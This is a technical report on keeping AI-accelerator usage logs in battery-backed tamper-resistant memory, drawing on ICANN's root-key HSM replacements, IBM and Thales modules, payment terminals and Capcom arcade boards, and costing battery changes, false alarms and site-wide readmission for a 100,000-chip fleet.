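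4. **Stopped logic.** Confirm erasure with the processor in reset, the clock stopped, and both the core and battery voltages lowered at various speeds, at room temperature and near the cold limit.
5. **Reading in place.** Have an independent laboratory try to read the keys from a battery-powered device, first with its enclosure and then without.
6. **Imprinting.** Age devices in heat with known keys for the equivalent of a full service life, erase them, and look for those keys in the start-up patterns.
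7. **Writing back.** Verify from the design files, and on finished chips, that no software or test port can set the counter or latest hash to an earlier value.

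## What operators of battery-backed devices have learned

Battery-backed devices can also lose their secrets without being attacked. Batteries age, devices get cold during shipping, and manufacturers discontinue products. The best-documented case involves the HSMs that hold the top signing key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

The nonprofit ICANN coordinates those names and looks after the key through the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Validating resolvers, the DNS servers that check signatures, trace every signature back to this root key. Each signing ceremony produces about three months of signatures, so the internet would not break at once if the key were lost, but ICANN would have to replace it before they ran out.

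### Four modules with batteries of the same age

ICANN began using four HSMs in 2010, two on each coast of the United States. They spend almost all their time unplugged in a safe. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year, which alternate between the two sites. If each ceremony lasts six hours, a module has main power for about 0.1% of the year. An accelerator in a data center might have main power for 99.9% of the year, so its battery would be needed for far less time than ICANN's.

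*Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* (Davies, 2015) explains why ICANN decided to replace all four of its modules after five years. The batteries had an expected life of ten years from manufacture, but the maker guaranteed only the first five years of use. All four modules still reported good batteries. Only the maker could change the batteries, so ICANN would have had to send its modules away. It bought new modules instead, so that the key would never leave its buildings.

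Three other modules held the same key, so one dead battery would not have mattered, but ICANN worried that batteries of similar age might all fail at about the same time. It therefore had the vendor supply new modules with different manufacture dates and batteries from different production runs, and planned to run them alongside the old ones for a while.

A hypothetical example shows how much it can help to use batteries from different production runs. Suppose each of four batteries has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 1% of production runs have a defect that kills every battery in the run that year. If all four batteries come from one run, the chance of losing them all rises to about 1 in 100. Taking two batteries from each of two runs lowers it to about 1 in 2,500.

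Public failure rates for such batteries are scarce, and ICANN's experience is too limited to estimate one. Four modules were in use for five years, a total of 20 module-years, with no reported battery failures. Even at a failure rate of 14% a year, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures over that period. The five years also cover only the first half of the batteries' expected life, when few should fail anyway.

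An average failure rate can hide the problem that worried ICANN. If battery lives average ten years with a standard deviation of one year, a fleet of 10,000 chips installed together would lose about 13 batteries in its first seven years and about 3,400 in the tenth year alone. An owner who wanted to destroy usage records could wait for that year, when deliberate losses would be hard to distinguish from ordinary battery failures. The verifier therefore needs to know the age and production run of each battery, as well as the number of failures.

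### The maker leaves the business

IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (April 2023) announced that the maker of the modules was leaving the business and would offer no successor. The modules could not export a key to another maker's product, so ICANN could not change vendors without also changing the root key.

The news reached IANA two weeks before it was due to generate the next root key on the same modules. IANA generated the key anyway to keep its options open, while buying spare modules and exploring whether the maker could recondition old ones with new batteries. By July, Mitchell (2023) was warning in *Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* that IANA would probably abandon the new key. The key never signed the root zone, and IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* now lists it as abandoned.

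Verisign, which signs the root zone from day to day with a separate key, used the same modules and had the same problem. Wessels (2025), in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, announced a switch to a Thales product on July 1, 2025, with a plan to switch back if something went wrong. Involving two organizations had not protected the root zone against the loss of one supplier.

The 2015 replacement had been much easier and took a few ceremonies, because the newer model came from the same vendor and could import the existing key. Changing vendors took three and a half years, from the announcement in April 2023 to the first use of a new key in October 2026.

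### A module that keeps its key without a battery

IANA wanted new modules that could keep their keys while stored in a safe without power for long periods. It preferred modules validated at Level 4, like the old ones, but would consider Level 3, which does not require sensors that work while the device is unplugged. It tested two products and chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, mainly for its built-in screen and its ability to back up keys to a dedicated HSM.

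IANA's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* gives two reasons for accepting Level 3. First, sensors need constant power, and "reliance on long-life batteries can be a single point of failure." Second, ICANN would respond to a break-in the same way whichever device it used, presumably by no longer trusting the key and replacing it.

The second argument depends on somebody noticing the break-in. Michael StJohns, a subscriber to ICANN's public mailing list, objected to it there in early 2024. He pointed out that removing the module's epoxy coating might make the electronics inoperable but would not necessarily make the key unrecoverable. An unpowered module seemed to have no way to wipe its storage, so an attacker with enough money might get the key out.

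Andres Pavez, ICANN's cryptographic key manager, replied that StJohns was correct and described procedures to address the risk. Each module will hold only one root key, and once that key is retired, staff will delete it and shred the module. Until then, staff keep the module in a numbered tamper-evident bag inside one safe and the credentials for using it in another. Pavez estimated that staff spend around 80% of each ceremony demonstrating that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

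The module also has a storage mode that helps with this. When staff put it away, it outputs a random string and a fingerprint computed from that string and the module's keys, firmware and settings. Staff can later use the fingerprint to check that none of these has changed. The check would reveal an alteration, but not that someone had read the key without changing anything. StJohns also asked why ICANN had not picked a related Thales model that can erase its key-encrypting key on tampering. Pavez's reply did not address this question.

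The choice seems reasonable for ICANN, which guards its own modules and would be the first to suffer if someone stole the key. A usage-log chip sits in a building controlled by the party that might want to attack it, so bags and safes would help only if someone else controlled access to the building. ICANN's decision is therefore evidence that a guarded room can replace a battery, but not that a chip in its owner's hands can do without one.

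Removing the battery did not give the modules a longer working life either. IANA plans to introduce six new modules in April 2027, three years after it introduced the first Thales modules, because each new root key gets new hardware.

### How the October 2026 rollover went

ICANN switched to the new root key on October 11, 2026. Four days later it said that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

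The few publicly reported problems affected systems that lacked the new key. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, mentions an administrator whose mail servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, could no longer look up signed domains, and email piled up. An owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. By then, IANA had been publishing the new key in the root zone for 21 months.

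A verifier of usage logs could face a worse version of this. It would keep its signing key in HSMs, and Petrie's 2025 design wires the matching public key permanently into each chip. If the HSM maker went out of business and the modules could not export the key, the verifier could not switch to a new one, because the chips would never accept it. Once the last module failed, every chip would halt. A chip maker could reduce the risk by wiring in several public keys, with the private keys stored in HSMs from different vendors.

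### IBM's cards and the loss of the factory key

Each IBM coprocessor generates a key pair at the factory, and IBM signs the public key to certify that the card is genuine. The card keeps the private key, which its owner cannot replace, in battery-backed memory. In its manual for the 4758, IBM warned that tampering with the card or removing its batteries would permanently erase this key.

The newer cards behave similarly. IBM warns owners of the 4769 that an accident can also trip the sensors, and that nobody can recover the card afterward.

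A bank that loses a card this way doesn't have to lose its data. It stores most of its working keys outside the card, encrypted under a master key, and can load the same master key into several cards. If one card fails, another can decrypt the working keys. The bank can't recover the failed card, however. That may be acceptable for a plug-in card, but an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars would need some way to be returned to service, such as the remanufacturing that Ascom Hasler used for its postage meters.

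Changing the batteries can accidentally erase a card's protected memory, and IBM has changed the procedure over the years. The 4758 has four batteries, so a full change took two of IBM's replacement kits, each with two batteries and a wired tray that powered the card during the change. The 4769 has two coin cells, and software can check whether they need replacing, according to IBM's *Replacing coprocessor batteries*. IBM has the technician connect a USB cable from a running computer to the 4769 and wait for a green light before removing the old cells. If the cable comes loose while it is powering the card, the card erases its protected memory.

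### Cold parcels and static shocks

A card in transit runs only on its batteries, and its sensors cannot distinguish the cold of a freezing truck from an attacker's freezing spray. IBM shipped the 4764 in an insulated box with gel packs, according to its *POWER7 information*. IBM tells owners of the 4769 to save the original packaging in case they have to move the card.

For the 4769, IBM allows temperatures down to −34 °C during shipping and 1 °C in storage. The shipping limit is four degrees above the temperature at which the card erases itself. An unheated warehouse in winter could fall below the storage limit without anyone noticing. IBM's *Transporting a coprocessor*, written for the 4767, warns that a card and its data may arrive damaged even if the customer follows every guideline.

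Handling can also cause data loss. Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM Battery* warns that a static shock can, in rare cases, trigger a tamper response that deletes all keys. Technicians have to remove the card from the computer to reach its battery, and removal counts as a tamper event. A setting the customer chooses determines whether removal deletes the keys.

Letting the customer control the tamper response makes sense when the customer owns the secrets. In a usage-log chip, the verifier would have to control it, because an owner planning to open the chip would turn it off.

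IBM cannot avoid these losses by shipping its cards without secrets, because the factory key proves that nobody tampered with a card on the way. If an accelerator stored its identity key in fuses, getting too cold during shipping would mean it had to be resynchronized, but it would still be usable.

### Thales devices with and without key-holding batteries

Thales has sold devices of both kinds, which makes the cost of a key-holding battery easy to see:

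| Device | What the battery does | If the battery fails or someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectServer PCIe | Preserves all keys when the computer is off | Keys disappear about 30 seconds after the battery is disconnected |
| Luna USB HSM 7 | Runs the clock | Owner has to set the time again; keys are unaffected |

Thales' *SafeNet ProtectServer PCIe HSM Installation* tells operators to test the card's battery with a software command and, if the charge is low, to back up the keys before turning off the computer. It also recommends disconnecting the battery when the card is stored without keys, so the battery lasts longer.

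The 30-second delay comes from capacitors on the card. The delay gives a technician time to correct a mistake, but it would give an attacker the same time if the tamper response only disconnected the battery. This is another reason for a usage-log chip to actively erase its memory.

The Luna USB needs almost none of this care. Thales' *Security in Operation* states that the clock battery should outlast the device. But the sensors work only while the device has main power, the gap StJohns objected to. The clock matters for the audit log, so ICANN's staff reset it at every ceremony. The module's status command shows only the most recent tamper event, even after several. A verifier would need the full list, because an owner could otherwise hide a serious alarm by triggering a harmless one after it.

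### Payment terminals: the bank can issue new keys

A payment terminal encrypts a customer's PIN for the bank, but it sits on a shop counter where a dishonest merchant, employee or visitor can reach it. The card industry's security standard for terminals, PCI PTS, requires a terminal to erase its secrets and stop working when someone breaks into it. Terminals commonly keep their keys in memory backed by a small lithium cell, which also powers switches and meshes inside the case.

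Dropping a terminal can briefly open one of those switches, and the circuit can't distinguish this from someone lifting the case. A flat battery also erases the keys. The screen then shows a tamper warning, which the merchant usually can't clear. The supplier has to replace the terminal or take it back, inspect it and load new keys in a secure facility. The merchant bears the cost of an accident, even though the protection mainly benefits banks and cardholders.

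This works on a large scale because the bank or its processor can always make new keys. In DUKPT, a widely used scheme, it holds a master secret and derives each terminal's starting key from that secret and a serial number. The terminal then uses a new key for each transaction and counts the transactions. After an erasure, the facility should load a starting key with a new serial number, because reusing the old number would repeat the same sequence of keys. The new serial number serves much the same purpose as a new epoch number in a usage log.

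The terminal also holds few records that exist nowhere else. The bank already has the payments it approved online, so an erasure can destroy only the records of payments that the terminal accepted offline and had not yet sent. A short checkpoint deadline similarly limits how many usage records a chip can lose in an erasure.

Some terminals have also had a mesh that covered the keys but not the wires around them. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson tapped two certified models without triggering the tamper response. They pushed a bent paper clip through an opening in a user-accessible compartment of one model, and inserted a needle through a small hole they drilled in the back of the other. Both tools reached the line between the card and the terminal, which could carry the PIN unencrypted. The link from an accelerator to a companion chip would need protection for the same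 reason.

### Arcade boards: the owners write the keys back

In 1993 the game company Capcom introduced an arcade system called CPS-2. Capcom's earlier games had been widely copied, so it encrypted the new ones and kept the decryption key in memory on the game board, powered by what collectors came to call a "suicide battery." Opening the case or letting the battery run down could erase the key, and the game would no longer start.

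Capcom designed the system for a few years of commercial use, but people kept the boards for decades. A buyer who had done nothing wrong could lose a game when the aging battery ran down, and only Capcom could reload the key. Owners learned to change the battery every few years, but many were too late.

Enthusiasts solved the problem in three stages. Around 2001, a group called CPS-2 Shock used working boards to extract decrypted versions of the games, which owners could put on dead boards by replacing the memory chips. In 2007, Andreas Naive and Nicola Salmoria worked out the encryption algorithm, which made it possible to recover the original keys. In 2016, Eduardo Cruz and his collaborators published a method for loading a key into a dead board's own memory. Hobbyists later made a small add-on that reloads the key every time the game starts, so the board no longer needs a battery.

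This helps arcade collectors, but it would be a complete failure for a usage log. The add-on writes an old value back into protected memory at every start, which none of the laser and freezing attacks described earlier did. Capcom's board had an unprotected route for loading keys, presumably the one its own factory used, and once people found it, the battery no longer mattered.

Capcom also used the same key for every board with a given version of a game, so one working board was enough to rescue all the dead ones. If each usage-log chip generates its own log key, as in the restart protocol, there is no shared secret to recover. The chip should also have no command for loading a key from outside.

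### Recovery without a backup

ICANN could have recovered even if the batteries in all its hardware security modules (HSMs) had failed. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the loss of all modules at once. Staff would load an encrypted backup into another HSM, using credentials held by at least five of seven volunteers from outside the organization. If fewer than five were available, or the backup was also lost, IANA would generate and publish a new key. IANA reviews the procedure every year.

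A usage log can't rely on backups, because an owner who could restore the chip's state from a backup could also restore an old state. The chip has to resynchronize instead.

A backup of the identity key would also be dangerous, because anyone who obtained it could impersonate the chip. A chip that loses this key therefore needs an inspection and a new key.

Somebody has to be able to inspect the chips and certify new identity keys for as long as the chips are in use. If only the chip's maker can certify a new key and it drops the product, operators will be in the same position as ICANN was in 2023, and as Capcom's customers were once the company lost interest in old games. To avoid this, the verifier could refuse to admit any chips until the maker has handed over the inspection instructions and authorized at least one other organization to certify replacement keys.

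## Running battery-backed devices across a data center

ICANN maintains a handful of modules and examines them in front of witnesses. A large AI site may have 100,000 accelerators, so an event that affects one in a thousand each year would happen there about twice a week. At that scale, ordinary technicians have to be able to handle keys, batteries and alarms as routine work, and the verifier has to judge most losses from records, without examining the chip.

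### One accelerator, from factory to scrap

The table assumes an accelerator in a board-level enclosure, with its identity key in fuses and its log state in battery-backed memory.

| Stage | What can erase the state | Who must act | Signs of an honest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key installation | Heat from soldering, a badly seated battery | Chip maker installs new keys | No log exists yet |
| Shipping and storage | Cold, shock, a flat battery | Buyer reports it; inspector checks the enclosure | Crate's temperature recorder shows cold; neighboring chips failed too |
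| First enrollment | Mistakes during installation | Operator declares the location; verifier opens an epoch | Chip had already proved that its state survived the journey |
| Normal running | Power cut with a weak battery, false alarm | Operator resynchronizes the chip | Loss rate matches other sites with the same batteries |
| Planned power-down | Battery runs out | Operator sends a closing entry first | Closing entry arrived before the loss |
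| Repair | Opening the enclosure | Authorized repairer restores and certifies it | Operator reported the fault first, and the faulty part confirms it |
| Resale | A second journey on an older battery | Seller closes the log; buyer enrolls the chip | As for shipping |
| Disposal | Deliberate erasure | Recycler destroys the chip; verifier revokes its key | Remains carry the right device number |

The verifier can keep the totals right without knowing whether a loss was accidental, because it counts the missing entries either way. It still needs to find out the cause, because someone may have opened the enclosure and copied the identity key, which stays valid after the loss.

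A single loss is weak evidence, since an owner can chill a crate or weaken a battery on purpose. The verifier can learn more by comparing many chips. If a fleet normally has 100 false alarms a year, that number will typically vary by about 10 by chance, so 130 would justify questions. Inspectors can then examine a random sample of the chips that reported a loss. Suppose an owner drills into 20 chips and hides them among 100 genuine false alarms. An inspector who examines 15 of the 120 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one drilled chip.

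An extra key is a bigger concern at the factory than a lost one, because an insider could divert an accelerator before its usage meter is fitted, then certify a software-only key to report in its place. Petrie and Aarne point out that such diversion is harder if the monitoring circuit is on the same die as the accelerator. They also suggest that every party watching the production line publish its own table of device keys, so that outsiders can check that the tables agree.

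The factory can start the log before the chip leaves. It opens an epoch with the total and the countdown both at zero, so the chip can sign messages but cannot compute. When the operator installs the chip, the chip signs its first checkpoint with the log key from the factory. A valid signature is good evidence that the battery and sensors worked for the whole journey. A chip that cannot produce one was unprotected for an unknown time, and an inspector should examine it before it enrolls. The verifier can also compare the factory's list with the chips that have enrolled and ask where the others are.

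O'Gara and colleagues compare supplying power during shipping to refrigerated transport, which shippers already provide for some goods. Putting a battery on the board is simpler, but it makes the accelerator subject to the rules for shipping lithium batteries.

### Shipping rules for lithium cells

International air transport rules treat lithium metal cells as dangerous goods, but the requirements are much lighter for cells installed in equipment if each contains no more than one gram of lithium. A CR2032 contains roughly 0.1 grams, a BR2477A about 0.3 and an AA-size lithium thionyl chloride cell about 0.7, so all three are under the limit. The cell design must also have passed a series of UN tests that include heat, vibration and short circuits. A package does not need the usual lithium battery mark if its only lithium cells are button cells installed in equipment.

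The rules also require packing that prevents equipment from switching on by accident. They exempt devices that stay on deliberately and can't produce dangerous heat, such as temperature recorders. A tamper circuit that draws 10 microamperes should qualify, but the maker ought to confirm that with its carriers.

Spare cells and returned devices are harder to ship. Passenger aircraft are not allowed to carry lithium metal cells packed on their own as cargo, so replacement batteries travel by surface or on cargo aircraft. Damaged cells that could overheat are banned from all aircraft. If a forklift crushes an accelerator and trips its alarm, the device may have to return to the factory by road or sea, which could take much longer than the three weeks assumed earlier. A battery holder outside the enclosure lets the operator remove the cell before shipping the device.

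### How often accelerators fail, and who repairs them

Published failure rates for GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator, range from under 1% a year to several percent a month, largely because they measure different things.

The most alarming failure rates are those for interrupted training jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. Most of these failures should not affect the protected memory.

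Physical replacement is much rarer. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives annual replacement rates of 0.36% for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82% for the newer H100 on Delta, an American research cluster. These rates are rough because only six cards needed replacing. Zeoli also explains that the often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year counts job interruptions, and that most memory errors need only a restart after the chip maps out the bad row. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a higher hardware failure rate from IBM, 2% to 5% a month, with many cases going back to the vendor.

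At Delta's rates, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would replace 360 to 820 of them a year, or one or two a day. With each replacement, the old chip's log ends and a new log starts for the new chip.

Many faults lie outside a board-level enclosure. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced about 32% of interruptions to the GPUs' memory, computing circuits and thermal parts, which the enclosure would contain. Technicians could fix most of the other problems, such as faulty cables, storage drives and host software, without opening the enclosure.

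Someone other than the owner must do repairs inside the enclosure, because the repairer opens a protected device and sends it back with a valid certificate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that they work only with the parts they were paired with. This blocks unauthorized swaps, but the repairer must then be able to create new pairs, and the verifier should receive a signed record of each new pair.

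Planned power-downs should cause very few log losses. A battery in good condition keeps the log through a weekend of electrical work, so announced maintenance does not by itself explain a missing log. The operator needs a closing entry only if a chip may stay in storage longer than its battery will last.

When a chip is resold, the seller sends a closing entry and the verifier finalizes the seller's total. The buyer then enrolls the chip at a declared address. If the seller doesn't send the closing entry, the chip won't compute for the buyer, so buyers have a reason to insist on it.

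Cheating through disposal is easier than breaking the log. An owner could report a working chip as scrap, disable its halt mechanism and keep using it. Figures in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜) imply that one Nvidia Rubin GPU can perform 3.5 × 10^16 low-precision operations a second. A hundred of them could perform up to 1.1 × 10^26 operations in a year, 11 times the EU AI Act's threshold. The verifier should therefore accept only physical remains or a certificate from a recycler it trusts as proof of disposal, and should continue to hold the operator responsible for any missing chip.

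### How long accelerators stay in service

An accelerator that is retired before its battery wears out never needs a replacement battery. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an old generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. Epoch AI's published analysis gives the same two numbers, but for the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The median was 2.7 years for all designs and 3.9 for the five most recent, which ranged from 2.3 to 4.5. By this measure, a five-year battery is enough, and a chip bought a year after its design's release has a year less of frontier use left. Petrie and Aarne count from the next generation's launch,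 which adds the time the older chip was already on sale and could push its useful life past five years.

Accelerators also stay in use after newer chips surpass them. Zeoli notes that Google retired its last P100 cloud machines in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft kept the V100 for eight years. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s under contracts that run into 2029, when those chips will be nine years old.

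A designer can't safely assume that AI chips will be retired early, because the market evidence is mixed. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) casts doubt on whether enough buyers exist for used accelerators, partly because each new generation does more work with the same electricity. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that operators replace ordinary servers after about 41 months. But *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September that H100 rents had risen 22% in a month because new chips were scarce. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* has since described a sudden oversupply.

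The verifier can't ignore old chips either. A fleet of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, far below current speeds, would perform 10^25 operations in about three days. O'Gara and colleagues add that a longer service life gives attackers more time to find a weakness.

A larger battery is the easiest solution. A year in storage with sensors running uses 9% of a BR2477A's charge. If the heat limits estimated earlier for smaller cells also apply to this one, it would then last about 18 years at 60 °C and 6.7 years at 70 °C. Nine years of service without a battery change seems feasible if the cell is kept out of the hot air.

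### Battery changes and false alarms in a fleet of 100,000

If the operator replaces every battery at five years, a fleet of mixed ages needs 20,000 changes a year, or 55 a day. At half an hour each, they take 10,000 hours a year, which is work for about six technicians. That is a lot compared with the 8 to 10 staff that the research firm Bernstein expects at the largest sites, according to 卜, and 53% of operators told Donnellan and colleagues that they have trouble filling vacancies. If the fleet was installed all at once, its 100,000 batteries come due in the same year, so the operator would have to start early and spread the work out, with batteries from several production runs, as ICANN did.

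Interruptions from battery changes could cost far more than the labor. Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional training job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes to restart. If each of the 55 daily changes stopped such a job, the job could lose more than nine hours a day. Technicians therefore have to change batteries with the power on, or while a server is already off for repair. A holder on the front panel would let them change the battery without sliding the server out of its rack.

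False alarms could cost more. If 0.1% of 100,000 accelerators had one each year, 100 would erase their secrets without cause. 卜 reports a Bernstein estimate from June 2026 of $55,000 for a Rubin GPU, plus memory that works out to about $15,000 per GPU. If the tamper response permanently disables the accelerators, the yearly loss is $7 million. If they only have to be sent away for three weeks, the lost time is worth $340,000 a year. This assumes $6.75 an hour, the September rent that 정 gives for Nvidia's B200.

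Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that operators might accept cost increases of up to 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support. Bernstein puts the price of a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at $9.1 million, so 100,000 GPUs would fill 1,389 racks and cost about $12.6 billion. The table assumes $5 for a cell and $80 an hour for a technician.

| Expense | Yearly cost | Five years' cost as a share of the purchase price |
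|---|---|---|
| Changing one battery per accelerator | $900,000 | 0.04% |
| Changing one battery per rack | $13,000 | Under 0.001% |
| 100 false alarms, accelerators disabled | $7 million | 0.28% |
| 100 false alarms, accelerators away for three weeks | $340,000 | 0.01% |
| Whole fleet idle for one hour a year | $675,000 | 0.03% |

All of these fit within a 1% limit, which allows about $1,260 per accelerator. Most of that would remain for the enclosure, sensors and inspections, which have no public prices. But if false alarms cause permanent disablement, a false-alarm rate of 0.36% a year would use up the 1% over five years. At 1% a year, the loss would be 2.8% of the purchase price, which only a legal requirement might justify.

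Rack prices are also rising quickly. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports analysts' estimates of $4 million for a Blackwell Ultra rack, $6 million to $9 million for Rubin and $21 million for the coming Rubin Ultra. If an enclosure around a whole rack disabled everything inside, one false alarm would cause a loss of that size.

### When the whole site restarts

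Data centers lose power more often than you might expect given their backup systems. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) found that 47% of surveyed operators had experienced an outage with some impact in the past three years. Power was the main cause of the latest one in 56% of cases, although only 85 operators answered that question. The backup equipment is often at fault. Among operators with a major power-related outage, 39% named failures of uninterruptible power supplies as a common cause, and 28% named generators. Donnellan and colleagues also report that some large AI training sites were built quickly with relatively little backup, though newer ones seem to have more.

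Chips with working batteries keep their logs through such an outage and need only a checkpoint within ten minutes of coming back. If the chips had no batteries, or if the same event tripped every temperature sensor, they would all have to resynchronize. The verifier should be ready for this, since 100,000 chips could request readmission at once.

Each readmission takes two signatures from the verifier, one on the admission and one on the acknowledgment of the chip's opening entry. If the verifier's HSMs can produce $S$ signatures a second, readmitting $N$ chips takes

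$$t = \frac{2N}{S}$$

The speeds below are assumptions, since HSMs differ widely. The cost is based on the B200 rent and assumes that a single training job waits for the last chip.

| Signatures per second | Time to readmit 100,000 chips | Rental value of the idle time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 minutes | $375,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 minutes | $37,500 |
| 10,000 | 20 seconds | $3,750 |

A thousand signatures a second looks adequate, because Salpekar and colleagues needed about 200 seconds just to connect 98,000 GPUs to one another, and a site recovering from a blackout must also restart its cooling and network. The messages are small even with the longer signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Each exchange is roughly 15 kilobytes, which adds up to 1.5 gigabytes for the whole site.

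The verifier could reduce the load further by signing admissions in batches. It would arrange 1,024 of them in a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left, and sign only that last hash. Each chip would receive the signature and the ten hashes needed to recompute the signed hash from its own admission. About 200 signatures would then replace 200,000.

Retries are a greater danger than the original requests. If every waiting chip retried after five seconds, the verifier would receive up to 20,000 requests a second and might spend all its time on duplicates. Chips should wait a random time before the first request and longer after each failure.

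A mass loss also adds a large amount of compute to the operator's total. Ten minutes at full speed on 100,000 Rubin GPUs is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth of the EU threshold. An operator near a legal limit could care more about avoiding that addition than about the few minutes of lost time.

### Ways to lighten the load

| Measure | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rack | Cuts battery changes to about 280 a year | Exposes the wires from accelerators to the module; one fault affects 72 accelerators |
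| Existing backup power | Needs no coin cells | No protection in transit, during repair or when the owner switches it off |
| Staggered restarts | Verifier needs less capacity | Some chips wait longer |
| Local verifier | Site can run without an outside connection | Puts a valuable target in the owner's building |
| Spare accelerators | Training continues while a chip waits | Money, and more chips to account for |

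A rack module would hold the keys and counters for all 72 accelerators in a rack, so the verifier would deal with 1,389 devices instead of 100,000. Ansari notes that enforcement is easier to harden when it is in one guarantee processor, but that this creates a single point of failure. With a rack module, that failure would affect the whole rack. A false alarm would stop all 72 accelerators, which together rent for about $490 an hour.

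A second module in each rack provides a backup if one fails, but it can also make rollback possible again. An owner could unplug the second module at noon, run the rack until evening, destroy the first module and present the second, whose counter still shows the noon total. To prevent this, the rack should require both modules to sign each entry. If one fails, the other must contact the verifier before signing entries alone.

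Most sites already have backup power. Among the operators surveyed by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% most commonly have a complete duplicate of their power equipment, and another 40% have at least one spare unit. This makes long outages rare, but the owner can still switch the power off. Backup power could replace the battery only where tamper sensing in an unplugged chip doesn't matter.

Staggering rack starts after a blackout adds almost no burden, because few operators would want to apply the full load in one step anyway. By 卜's figures, a Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts, so 1,389 racks need about 306 megawatts. If the racks start over ten minutes, the verifier receives 167 requests a second and needs only about 330 signatures a second.

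A local verifier protects against network outages, which batteries do not. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk found that fiber and cable faults were the leading cause of publicly reported IT outages in 2025. With a ten-minute checkpoint deadline, a cut cable would halt the whole site, and a four-hour halt would cost $2.7 million in rent. The cheapest precaution is a second connection, perhaps by satellite, since the site's checkpoints need only a few megabits a second.

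A signing device inside the building could acknowledge checkpoints and readmit chips during a network failure. It would also suit operators that isolate their systems from the internet for security, a practice that O'Gara and colleagues want such designs to accommodate. The central verifier would certify the device's key for that site only, perhaps for a day at a time. But if the owner destroyed the device and the chips' state together after a day without contact, 100,000 Rubin GPUs could have done 3 × 10^26 operations with no surviving record. The site would have to accept having all of those operations counted against it, and the device would need its own battery, regular inspections and a better enclosure than the chips have.

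Operators already keep spares. In Meta's system, standby GPUs replace failed ones, which avoids an allocation step that can take five minutes. Few extra spares would be needed, because 100 false alarms a year, each removing an accelerator for three weeks, would leave about six missing at any time. The recent failure data also make sealed racks look more practical. At a failure rate of 0.82% a year, a rack of 72 accelerators would lose about three in five years, compared with 16 at the 5% rate assumed earlier. Other parts inside the rack would still need repair.

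### The verifier's power to halt a site

If chips stop when they receive no acknowledgments, the verifier can shut them down by withholding acknowledgments. Doing so for ten minutes could idle 100,000 accelerators with a combined rental value of $16 million a day. Delay alone could do serious damage, because a conventional training job needs every GPU working at once. Refusing to readmit a few chips would stop all the others until the operator brought in spares.

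The verifier might use this power in a trade dispute, under government orders, or by mistake. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a body with such control also becomes a target for attackers, even if it never abuses that control. They cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design with built-in access for the authorities, which never came into wide use. Operators and foreign governments could reject usage logs for similar reasons.

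One safeguard is to divide the authority to sign acknowledgments among several organizations. If a chip accepts an acknowledgment with valid signatures from any $k$ of $n$ organizations, then $k$ of them can collude to approve a false log, and $n - k + 1$ can halt the site by refusing to sign. With five organizations and $k = 3$, either abuse requires three of them. Lowering $k$ to 2 raises the number needed to halt the site to four, but it lets two organizations approve a false log. The choice of $k$ depends on whether the parties fear cheating or coercion more.

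The rules could also leave the verifier little discretion. It would have to acknowledge every valid checkpoint, whatever the total, and leave penalties to courts or the treaty's procedures. It would also have to record a signed reason for any refusal in a public log, and the operator could claim compensation for unjustified delays.

A reserve allowance would give those procedures time to work. Each chip could be allowed, say, 72 hours of computing without acknowledgments once a year. It would keep counting its usage during that time and, if its state survived, report all of it afterward. The risk is that an owner uses the reserve and then destroys the state. The verifier would then have to count the full reserve against the owner, which is up to 9 × 10^26 operations across 100,000 Rubin GPUs.

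Rival countries might refuse any halt. Their chips could instead keep running past the deadline and mark later entries as unacknowledged. This removes the verifier's leverage over running chips, although a chip that lost its state would still need readmission. It also removes the fixed limit on how much work a loss of state can hide, so a chip that was out of contact for a month and then lost its state could have done a month of unrecorded work.
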